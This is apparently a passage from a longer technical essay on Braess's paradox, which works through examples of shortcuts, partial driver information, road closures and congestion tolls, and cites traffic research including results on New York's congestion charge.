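In Braess's own example, which has six cars, each trip takes 83 units of time before a new road opens and 92 afterwards (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020, *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*). The usual textbook version has 4,000 drivers who travel from Start to End through either of two towns, A and B. The road from Start to A takes x/100 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes and the road from B to End takes x/100. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

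Now a shortcut opens from A to B that takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road from Start to B. For the same reason, the road from B to End is always faster than the one from A to End. Everybody therefore drives from Start to A, takes the shortcut to B and goes on to End. The trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

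Traffic need not oscillate here. The two roads that slow down with traffic never take more than 40 minutes, so every report, however old, shows that the route with the shortcut is the fastest. Drivers who stray from it return after the next report. The equilibrium is stable but inefficient, and drivers lose the 15 minutes even if traffic never deviates from it.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues tested the paradox in a laboratory in 2009 by having people choose routes first without the extra road and then with it. According to Bittihn and Schadschneider, the participants reached the equilibrium in both cases. With the extra road, the fluctuations shrank but trips took longer.

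### If only some drivers know the shortcut

The following worked example is a calculation from the standard network, not a published result. Suppose that the shortcut is an unmarked lane and only a share f of the drivers know about it. All of them use it, and the others still split evenly between the two old routes. Each of the two congestible roads then carries every informed driver and half of the others:

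$$4000f+\frac{4000(1-f)}{2}=2000(1+f)$$

It therefore takes 20(1 + f) minutes. Informed drivers use both of these roads, so their trip takes 40 + 40f minutes. The others use one of them and a 45-minute road, which takes 65 + 20f minutes in total. The average over all drivers is

$$f(40+40f)+(1-f)(65+20f)=65-5f+20f^2$$

| Informed share | Informed drivers (minutes) | Other drivers (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
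|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 1/8 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.69 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 80 | – | 80 |

The average travel time is lowest when an eighth of the drivers know the shortcut, and this is also the social optimum. When a quarter know it, the average is back at 65 minutes, and it keeps rising as that share grows.

The first driver to find the shortcut saves 25 minutes. But this driver also uses the second congestible road, delaying 2,000 other people by 0.01 minutes each, or 20 minutes in total. The discovery still saves 5 minutes overall. As more drivers find the shortcut, each saves less and delays more people. When one eighth of drivers know the shortcut, the next driver to find it saves 22.5 minutes and delays others by a total of 22.5 minutes. After that, each discovery increases total travel time.

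Drivers have no reason to stop there, because someone who learns of the shortcut saves 25 − 20f minutes, always at least 5, compared with staying uninformed. Yet once more than five eighths of drivers know about it, even the informed ones take longer than the 65 minutes everyone needed before anyone knew.

Withholding traffic reports has a different effect from hiding a road. Commuters who know the map don't need a report to take the shortcut, because it is the best choice every day. If a service stopped publishing travel times, the 80-minute equilibrium would therefore remain.

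### Why averaging cannot cure the paradox

Averaging has no effect on the standard network. Any average of past travel times on a congestible road is also at most 40 minutes, so every driver still chooses the shortcut, however long the averaging window is.

With more traffic, the paradox and overreaction can occur together. If 6,000 people make the trip, 3,000 use the shortcut at equilibrium and 1,500 take each of the old routes. All three routes then take 90 minutes, compared with 75 without the shortcut. Since the three are equally fast, delayed reports could make drivers swing between them. Averaging the reports over a suitable period might stop the swing, but everyone's trip would still take 90 minutes.

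Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated both problems with individual cars on Braess's network. Each road is a row of cells, and a car can move forward only if the next cell is empty. In one version, each driver remembers the last 30 trips and picks the route with the lowest average time. In the other, drivers use an app that estimates travel times from the current number of cars on each road. Both kinds of driver choose at random a tenth of the time and ignore very small differences in travel time.

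In a case with 248 cars, the new road lengthened trips from about 764 time steps to between roughly 895 and 978. Drivers who averaged their own experience settled into the slower equilibrium and mostly kept their routes, while app users fluctuated strongly around it. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020), a companion paper, also tested mixtures of the two kinds of driver. The new road made trips longer in every mixture, and drivers switched routes more often as the share of app users rose.

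With 154 cars, however, the new road should have shortened trips slightly, from about 691 steps to 670. Drivers who relied on their averaged experience got this improvement, but the app users' fluctuations pushed travel times above those without the road. A city that looked only at travel times could have mistaken the slowdown for Braess's paradox and closed a useful road.

The comparison between the two kinds of driver does not isolate the effect of averaging. Each driver with a memory had a different record of past trips, whereas the app gave everyone the same estimates. These estimates were also wrong by up to almost 30% in the case with 154 cars, because they ignored queues at the junctions. But the case with 248 cars supports the main point, since drivers with steady, averaged information still had the longer trip.

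### Drivers who learn a road and lose time

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, asked when learning about more of the road network can harm the drivers who learn it. In their model, each group of drivers knows certain roads and can use only routes made up of those roads. At equilibrium, every driver takes the fastest of these routes. The informational Braess's paradox occurs if one group learns of additional roads and its trips take longer at the new equilibrium, while the group sizes, the other groups' knowledge and the roads themselves stay the same.

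The next example is theirs, with the units changed to minutes and thousands of drivers. Two roads, P and Q, lead from home to a town, and two others, R and S, lead from the town to work. A bypass goes straight from home to work. At first, a group of 3,250 drivers knows Q, R and the bypass, and another group of 1,000 knows P, S and the bypass. The larger group then learns about P.

| Road | Minutes with x thousand drivers | Drivers before | Drivers after |
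|---|---|---|---|
| P (home to town) | 5x | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Q (home to town) | 7.5 + 10x | 750 | 0 |
| R (town to work) | 13⅓x | 750 | 1,500 |
| S (town to work) | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bypass | 10x | 2,500 | 2,750 |

At first, every trip takes 25 minutes. When the larger group discovers P, drivers from this group switch to it because P takes 5 minutes and Q takes 15. This slows P down for the second group, which moves to the bypass. S is now empty, because the larger group does not know it exists, even though it is the only road that never slows down. More cars now use R and the bypass, and every trip takes 27.5 minutes.

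Even if everybody knew about all five roads, the trip would still take 27.5 minutes, calculated from the same travel times. The drivers were better off when each group was unaware of a different road, because the groups then took different routes.

The hidden-shortcut example varies the number of informed drivers, and each driver who learns of the shortcut has a shorter trip than if they had remained uninformed. Acemoglu and colleagues instead compare the same group before and after all its members learn something together. Learning together can lengthen a group's trips in the standard network too. If more than five eighths of the drivers learn of the shortcut at once, their trips go from 65 minutes to 40 + 40f minutes, which is longer. A smaller group would gain, even if it made the average trip across all drivers longer.

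By contrast, when the drivers who wrongly avoided Pigou's narrow road learn the truth, their own trips take as long as before. Only the drivers who already used the narrow road lose time, so this is not an informational Braess's paradox.

### Networks where it cannot happen

On parallel roads from one place to another, learning about an extra road can never slow down the drivers who learn of it. If it did, every road they used before must have become slower, because otherwise they could have stayed on it and avoided the loss. A road slows down only if it carries more cars, so other drivers must have moved onto the roads that slowed down from roads that did not. But those other drivers had no reason to move, because the roads they left were already at least as good and are now better by comparison, so the learners cannot have lost time.

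Acemoglu and colleagues extend this result to a larger class of networks, which they call "series of linearly independent". A network is linearly independent if each route includes at least one road that no other route uses, and the larger class contains any network made of one or more of these joined end to end. The informational paradox cannot occur in this class, regardless of the travel times or what each group knows. In every other network with a single origin and destination, the paradox occurs for some combination of travel times and knowledge.

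The example with five roads shows that a single road can make the paradox possible. Without the bypass, the network would consist of two pairs of parallel roads joined at the town, and the paradox could not occur. Adding the bypass leaves the route along P and R with no road of its own, because other routes also use P and R. The bypass also avoids the town, so the network can no longer be divided there.

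Braess's original paradox requires a more specific layout. Milchtaich (2006) proved that series-parallel networks, in which no two routes use a road in opposite directions, are the only ones where it cannot occur for any travel times. The standard network is not series-parallel, because one route could take the shortcut from A to B and another from B to A. The five roads with the bypass are series-parallel, so adding a road there can never hurt drivers who all know the whole network, though it can hurt drivers who know only part of it. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, in a series-parallel network, a group cannot lose by learning all the roads if everyone else already knows them.

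Few real street networks belong to the safe class, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the informational paradox is difficult to rule out in practice. But their theorem shows only that some travel times would cause it, and they do not say how likely those travel times are.

Estimates of how common Braess's original paradox is vary with the kind of network. In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) assign each of the five roads in Braess's layout to a class, from motorways down to minor roads. Each step down multiplies the travel time on an empty road by one factor and the delay caused by each extra car by another. If the two factors are equal, the paradox cannot occur. If the first factor is 1.1 and the classes are drawn at random from ten, at most about 1.1% of the combinations allow it at any level of traffic. But Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that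 large random networks are likely to have some level of demand at which removing certain roads would shorten trips. A large network has many sets of roads that could be removed, so the paradox can be rare at any one shortcut and still exist somewhere in a city.

The harm is also limited when travel times rise linearly with traffic. Whatever each group knows, the average trip at equilibrium takes at most a third longer than under the best division of drivers among the routes they know. The same limit applies to fully informed drivers. A single group can fare worse. In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, its trips take twice as long as they would at the social optimum.

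### Closing a road compared with hiding it

The classic remedy is to remove the shortcut that causes the delay. On the standard network, this cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65, which is only 19 seconds longer than the social optimum. Hiding the shortcut from seven eighths of the drivers would save those 19 seconds, but if more than a quarter of drivers found out about it, closing it would work better.

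The comparison depends on the amount of traffic. In the standard network with D drivers, the best share of drivers to inform is 4,500/D − 1. If this exceeds 1, it is best to inform everyone, and if it is negative, it is best to inform nobody. The table gives the average trip time in minutes, again by calculation.

| Drivers | Open and known to all | Closed | Best informed share | Average at that share |
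|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 55 | 100% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 56.3 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 65 | 12.5% | 64.7 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 70 | 0% | 70 |

The shortcut reduces travel times when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers. Between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, it increases them, which is Braess's paradox. Above 9,000, the two congestible roads are so slow that nobody uses the shortcut. As Moreira and Zverovich note, Pas and Principio found in 1997 that such a network can show the paradox only at intermediate demand.

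Hiding has a clearer advantage in an example from *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. In terms of commuting, 1,500 drivers an hour travel from a suburb to a city, either directly in 60 minutes or through a village, which takes 15 minutes to reach and is 30 minutes from the city. Another 1,500 drivers an hour start in the village and have to use the same 30-minute road, which can carry 2,000 an hour. Suburban drivers crowd onto that road until the queue adds 15 minutes. Their trip through the village then takes 60 minutes, the same as the direct route, and the villagers need 45 minutes instead of 30. Closing the road from the suburb to the village saves every villager 15 minutes, and the suburban drivers still need 60.

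However, the road from the village has room for 500 more cars an hour. If at most a third of the suburban drivers knew the detour, they would each save 15 minutes and no queue would form. If slightly more knew it, a queue would form and grow until the whole benefit had disappeared.

In principle, hiding a road from all drivers can do everything that closing it can, because drivers can't choose a road they don't know about. Hiding can also do more, because a service can hide different roads from different drivers. In the example with the bypass, fully informed drivers took at least 27.5 minutes whichever road was closed, but the two groups took only 25 minutes when each knew a different part of the network. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open how to find the best set of roads for each group to know.

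Finding the best roads to close is already hard. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, surveys proofs that closing roads can shorten trips by a factor of at most 4/3 when travel times rise linearly with traffic. The standard network reaches this limit with 4,500 drivers, where closing the shortcut cuts the trip from 90 minutes to 67.5. When travel times rise more steeply, closing roads can shorten trips by a factor of n/2 in a network with n junctions, but a city might have to close many roads at once. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) notes that even checking whether a network has the paradox is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

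In Stuttgart, major road investments in the city centre failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street, according to a 1970 report by Murchland that Moreira and Zverovich cite. This fits Braess's paradox, but closing a road can also relieve congestion by leading people to make fewer trips. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more traffic, but fewer cars crossed the river in total.

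Closing a road treats all drivers alike and does not depend on a secret. If the shortcut is hidden instead and an eighth of the drivers know about it, they need 45 minutes and everyone else needs 67.5, so a driver who learns of it from a colleague or a rival app saves 22.5 minutes a day. A toll could also limit use of the shortcut without hiding it. The main drawback of closing the shortcut is that drivers also lose it on quiet days, when it would save 2,000 drivers 15 minutes each. A city could avoid this by closing it only during the rush hour. A navigation service could recommend it only when traffic is light, but drivers who had used it in the evening would still know about it the next morning.

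## Tolls compared with changes to information

Hiding the shortcut on Braess's network helps only while most drivers don't know about it. A toll can produce the same split of traffic even if every driver knows every road, because it changes the cost of a route. In theory, the right toll eliminates the entire loss from selfish routing. But it may not reduce swings in traffic between roads, and a toll that rises and falls with congestion can make them worse.

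### Why a marginal-cost toll leads to the social optimum

When one more driver joins a road that already carries x drivers, total travel time grows in two ways. The newcomer spends the travel time t(x) on the road, and also slows down each of the x others by t′(x), the slope of the travel-time curve. Together, this adds

$$t(x)+x\,t'(x)$$

A selfish driver considers only the first term. A marginal-cost toll charges the driver for the second, which is the delay they cause everyone else. Tolls here are given in minutes, so a one-minute toll is the amount of money a driver would pay to save one minute.

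At the social optimum, moving a driver to another route cannot reduce total travel time. The time a driver adds to the total must therefore be the same on every route in use, and no lower on the unused ones. If each road's toll equals x t′(x) at the optimal traffic, a driver's travel time plus tolls equals this added time. No driver can then gain by switching, so the social optimum is a Wardrop equilibrium under these tolls. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, credit the idea to Pigou.

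On Pigou's two roads, at the optimum, half of the drivers take the narrow road, which then takes 10 minutes. The marginal-cost toll there is worth another 10 minutes, so travel time plus toll comes to 20 minutes on both roads. No driver is worse off than without the toll, and the authority collects money worth an average of 5 minutes per driver.

### Who pays on Braess's network

On the standard network with 4,000 drivers, the optimum has 500 drivers on the shortcut and 2,250 on each congestible road, which then takes 22.5 minutes. One more driver would delay each of the 2,250 by 0.01 minutes, so the toll on each of these roads is 22.5 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then 22.5 + 22.5 + 45 = 90 minutes on an old route and 45 + 45 = 90 minutes on the route with the shortcut, which uses both congestible roads. The average trip takes 64.69 minutes, the same as when one driver in eight knows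 the hidden shortcut.

Tolls and changes to information burden different drivers, though. The table gives each driver's travel time plus tolls, minus any refund, in minutes. Without intervention, every driver's trip takes 80 minutes.

| Policy | 500 drivers on the shortcut | 3,500 other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden shortcut | 45 | 67.5 |
| Tolls on both congestible roads, no refund | 90 | 90 |
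| The same tolls, revenue shared equally | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Toll of 22.5 minutes on the shortcut only, no refund | 67.5 | 67.5 |

The tolls turn the informed drivers' advantage of 22.5 minutes into revenue. If the authority keeps the money, every driver is 10 minutes worse off than with no toll. If it divides the money equally among the drivers, each share is worth 25.3 minutes, which leaves every driver 15.3 minutes better off than with no toll.

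Cole and colleagues prove that, when travel times rise linearly with traffic, marginal-cost tolls without a refund never leave drivers better off overall. If a road takes c + kx minutes when x cars use it, the toll is kx. Each driver's total cost is then c + 2kx, the road's travel time with twice as many cars. Drivers on Braess's network therefore bear the same cost as if 8,000 people used it without tolls, which is 90 minutes each.

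A toll worth 22.5 minutes on the shortcut alone produces the same traffic, with 500 drivers on the shortcut, and everyone's travel time plus toll is 67.5 minutes. A toll worth 25 minutes or more would empty the shortcut, as closing it would, so everyone would drive for 65 minutes and pay nothing. Cole and colleagues show that with linear travel times, no set of unrefunded tolls can do better than closing the right roads. With nonlinear travel times, tolls can do much better than closures.

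All of this assumes that drivers value time equally. Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg (2014), in *Route choice in the presence of a toll road*, cite estimates that value time at $10 to $20 an hour. At those rates, saving 22.5 minutes on the shortcut is worth between $3.75 and $7.50, so a $6 toll would reserve it for people who value their time highly, many of them presumably richer. According to *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026), earlier research has established exactly which traffic patterns tolls can produce when drivers value time differently, but mainly for steady traffic.

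### A fixed toll and a swing

In the two-road model of Krall and colleagues, drivers respond only to the difference in cost between the roads, so an equal fixed toll on both cancels out. It does not change the clearing rate, the response strength or the critical delay, which is 5.5 at an inflow of 1.1. A fixed toll on one road shifts the equilibrium, but it adds only a constant to the cost difference, so drivers react as strongly as before to a given change in reported travel times.

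A fixed toll can still help indirectly if it leads some people not to drive. In the model, reducing the inflow by 7% raises the critical delay from 5.5 to 12.6, and reducing it by 11% makes the equilibrium stable at every delay. The benefit comes from lighter traffic, so any other way of removing the same number of cars would work as well.

### Tolls that follow the traffic

A responsive toll rises when a road fills up and falls when it empties. If the toll is based on old traffic data, drivers get the same outdated information twice, in the reported travel time and in the price.

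In the half-hourly example with β = 0.1 per minute, a split of 520 to 480 gives trips of 15.2 and 14.8 minutes. Without tolls, 510 drivers in the next group choose the faster road, and the swing dies away. If the authority charges each group the marginal-cost toll calculated from the previous group, the toll is 5.2 minutes on the busier road and 4.8 on the other. The costs become 20.4 and 19.6 minutes, twice as far apart, so 520 drivers choose the cheaper road. In the following group, about 520 choose the original road again, so the swing hardly shrinks.

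In the two-road model, a toll that rises as steeply as the travel time doubles the response strength, from 0.506 to 1.012. The critical delay calculated from the model then falls from 5.5 to 1.9, or from 55 minutes to 19 if an empty road takes 10 minutes to drive.

Doubling is correct when travel times rise linearly. In this model they rise ever more steeply, so a full marginal-cost toll destabilizes traffic more. Como and Maggistro (2019), in *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks*, give a toll formula under which travel time plus toll equals 1 divided by the slope of the outflow curve. This sum rises sharply as a road approaches its capacity. At an inflow of 1.1, the toll would raise the response strength to about 3.4 and lower the critical delay to 0.5, or 5 minutes.

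The same toll has the opposite effect if it is current. Suppose the travel times are old, but a sign at the entrance to each road shows a toll based on the present load, and drivers can still turn away. If the toll is as steep as the travel time, small imbalances follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-(a+b)\,x(t)-b\,x(t-\tau)$$

The toll raises the clearing rate to 0.813, which exceeds the response strength of 0.506, so the equilibrium is stable however old the travel times are. Drivers come close to this case when they read the toll on a sign at the entrance to an express lane, but not when they look it up at home and reach the road 20 minutes later.

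### Simulations and proofs

Como and Maggistro tested both kinds of toll on five simulated roads with Braess's layout. When drivers had current information, traffic settled sooner and closer to the social optimum with responsive tolls than with constant ones. When drivers learned of travel times and tolls late, traffic with responsive tolls still settled at a delay of 9 time units, but it oscillated at longer delays, and the swings grew with the delay. With constant tolls, it settled at every delay they tried, including 10 and 20.

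The condition "b below a" explains this contrast. Drivers in the simulation revise their routes at a rate of 0.1 per time unit, which takes the place of the clearing rate. With constant tolls, the response strength calculated from the published settings is about 0.09. This is below 0.1, so no delay can destabilise the traffic. Responsive tolls raise the response strength to about 0.21, and the formula then gives a critical delay of about 11. The simulated limit of 9 is slightly lower, partly because the roads take time to fill and empty.

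Responsive tolls have a practical advantage that these simulations do not capture. To set a constant toll, the authority must know demand and calculate the optimal traffic on the whole network, and the toll becomes wrong when demand changes or an accident blocks a road. A responsive toll requires only the traffic on its own road and how travel time there varies with traffic. Como and Maggistro prove that such tolls bring traffic close to the social optimum from any starting point under certain conditions. Information must be current, drivers must change their preferences slowly and almost always choose the route with the lowest total of travel time and toll, and the outflow from each road must always rise with the traffic on it. The roads modelled by Krall and colleagues do not meet the last condition once they are congested.

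A compromise is to let the toll follow traffic slowly. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, study parallel roads on which the authority moves each toll a small part of the way towards the current marginal cost:

$$\text{new toll}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{old toll}+\alpha\,x\,t'(x)$$

This toll scheme uses the same recursive filter, but applies it to the price instead of the reported travel time. If tolls change much more slowly than traffic, both end up near the social optimum with high probability, even though arrivals and departures are random.

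The proof does not cover long information delays, but the two-road model suggests that slow tolls are safe there too. If the toll rises with traffic as steeply as the travel time does and passes through a filter with a time constant of 50, the critical delay is 5.4, almost the same as with no toll. But on roads that take 10 minutes to drive when empty, such a toll would take more than eight hours to make most of its adjustment to a lasting change in traffic, so it could adapt to the usual demand but not to an accident.

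Traffic can settle even when tolls are based on old data. *A Study of Truck Platooning Incentives Using a Congestion Game* (2013) simulates drivers who choose when to travel and pay a congestion tax. In one version, the authority announces each day's taxes 30 days ahead, based on traffic on the day of the announcement. The number of vehicles in each time slot fluctuates more than with immediate taxes but still reaches an equilibrium. This fits the general rule that delay is harmless when the response is weak enough, although the simulated drivers choose departure times, not routes.

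Engineers can also design a responsive toll for stability from the start. High-occupancy-toll lanes are free for cars with several occupants, and other drivers pay a toll that can vary with congestion, as on Interstate 15 in San Diego. *Stable dynamic pricing scheme independent of lane-choice models for high-occupancy-toll lanes* (2024) proposes a pricing rule that does not depend on a particular model of how drivers choose lanes and checks its stability numerically.

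### A toll road in the laboratory

Knorr and colleagues asked groups of 18 people to choose between a toll road and a free main road for 50 rounds. The toll road cost 30 cents plus 1 cent for each person on it, and the main road cost 3 cents for each person on it. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the toll road, and everybody pays 36 cents.

Each version had six groups. In the first version, people saw only the results of earlier rounds. In the second, they also learned how many people intended to take each road and could then change their minds. In the third, this information cost 6 cents, and on average only 2.4 people per round bought it.

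| Version | Standard deviation of the number on the main road |
|---|---|
| Earlier results only | 2.17 |
| Free look at everyone's intentions | 1.75 |
| Look for 6 cents | 1.44 |

If each person had independently taken the main road with probability two thirds, the standard deviation would have been 2.0. A fixed toll on its own therefore did not make people coordinate better than chance. But they learned over time. The average number on the main road rose from 10.9 in the first ten rounds to 11.6 in the last ten, and the fluctuations shrank.

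Fluctuations were smallest when few people had the extra information, which supports informing only some drivers. But those people saw the intentions for the round in progress, so the result concerns fresh information. The result also differs from that of Helbing and colleagues, who found that charging for recommendations made the whole group do worse. In their experiment, the advice worked only if many people followed it, while in this one two or three people could correct a small imbalance by themselves.

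The experiment had no version without a toll, so it cannot show whether tolls increase or reduce swings. But it illustrates how a fixed toll can raise the average travel time at equilibrium. Without the toll, about 14 people would take the faster toll road at equilibrium, and the average travel time would be about 13.6 units. With the toll, the equilibrium average is 26 units, calculated from the travel times in the experiment. Selfish choices on these two roads would be almost optimal without a toll, so any large charge on one of them moves people away from a nearly optimal split.

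### New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, drivers of most passenger vehicles have had to pay $9 to enter Manhattan's central business district during the day. The daytime charge does not change with traffic, so it is a fixed toll in the sense used here and adds no feedback.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect of New York's congestion charge, using Google Maps data to compare the city with other large US cities. The charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. Speeds also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers heading for the zone often use. Each trip outside the zone gained little, but these trips vastly outnumber the charged ones, so they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

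The comparison with other cities matters because simpler measures give conflicting results. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), the city's indicator based on yellow taxis fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. Speeds could fall even if the charge worked, since traffic might have slowed even more without it. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* judges the first year's results more modest than its author had expected, which was a rise in speeds of 4 to 5% in the zone and 1 to 2% outside. State officials had used the author's traffic model in writing the law.

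The number of vehicles is less disputed. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%. SparkyData finds that entries have fallen further since then.

These figures describe traffic volume and speed, and nobody has used them to test for swings between routes. Cook and colleagues find that a small reduction in traffic produces a large gain in speed. In the two-road model, a small reduction near capacity has the same effect and also makes traffic more stable. New York's charge may therefore have damped some oscillations by removing cars, but no measurement shows that it did.

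### Tolls that make information safe

Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, asked whether tolls can prevent information from making traffic worse at equilibrium. In their model, an operator knows the state of several parallel roads and sends all drivers the same truthful message, which may be detailed or vague. Without tolls, the message can shorten or lengthen the average trip, but the right tolls ensure that the message never lengthens it.

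For each message, the operator finds the division of traffic with the lowest expected travel time given that message, and sets tolls equal to the expected marginal cost at that division. The tolls lead drivers to sort themselves into that division. On average, it is at least as good as the best division without the message, since the operator could always have kept that one.

Ambrogio and colleagues' example, with a steady road and a variable one, shows how much the adjustment matters. The table gives the average trip time in minutes, calculated from their travel times and excluding tolls.

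| Tolls | Drivers know only the odds | Drivers know what kind of day it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Fixed, set for an average day | 23.95 | 23.95 |
| Adjusted to what drivers know | 23.95 | 23.15 |

Only the adjusted tolls make the information useful, and they reach the social optimum. On good days, the toll on the variable road is 5 minutes higher than on the steady one, and on bad days it is 3 minutes lower. Unlike private recommendations, which reached the same average, the tolls still work if a rival app reveals the true conditions.

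Ferguson and colleagues also simulated two roads with very uncertain travel times. More precise messages lengthened the average trip without tolls and shortened it with tolls. Their guarantee does not cover tolls that stay the same regardless of the message, which they leave to future work.

Sometimes a fixed toll is enough. In the accident-warning experiment of Wijayaratna and colleagues, the warning did harm by drawing people onto the shortcut on normal days. Based on the experiment's travel times, a toll of 3 units on the shortcut would keep everybody off it, and the predicted total cost would be 192 with or without the warning. The theorem does not cover these roads because they are not parallel, but the reasoning behind it still applies.

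The guarantee concerns travel time at equilibrium and assumes that the message is current. A toll tied to news of an accident does not make drivers react more strongly to each other's route choices, because the toll stays the same while traffic shifts between the roads. But if the news arrives late, both the message and the toll direct drivers to the wrong road.

### Five remedies side by side

The table compares the remedies for drivers who choose between routes with old information.

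| Remedy | Stability | Equilibrium | Fairness | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Long windows help when reports are old; short windows can make swings worse | Unchanged | Everyone gets the same report, but all learn of accidents late | Past travel times and the age of the report |
| Withholding | Helps when reports are old; harmful when they are fresh and traffic varies by chance | Changes, for better or worse | Some drivers know less than others; rotation can even this out for changing conditions | How the uninformed choose, and how many drivers use other sources |
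| Slower switching | Usually helps, but not if drivers imitate each other on congested roads with a fixed outflow | Unchanged | Some drivers stay on the slower road while others move, and rule-breakers may gain | The age of the report and how steeply travel times rise |
| Fixed tolls | No direct effect; helps if fewer people drive | Optimal if the tolls are right, possibly worse if they are wrong | Same price for all, which weighs more on poorer drivers unless they get a refund | Demand, travel-time curves for the whole network and the value of time |
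| Responsive tolls | Can help if current; worsen swings if old, unless they change slowly | Close to optimal, and adapts to demand | As for fixed tolls, with less predictable prices | Current traffic and the travel-time curve on each road, and the value of time |
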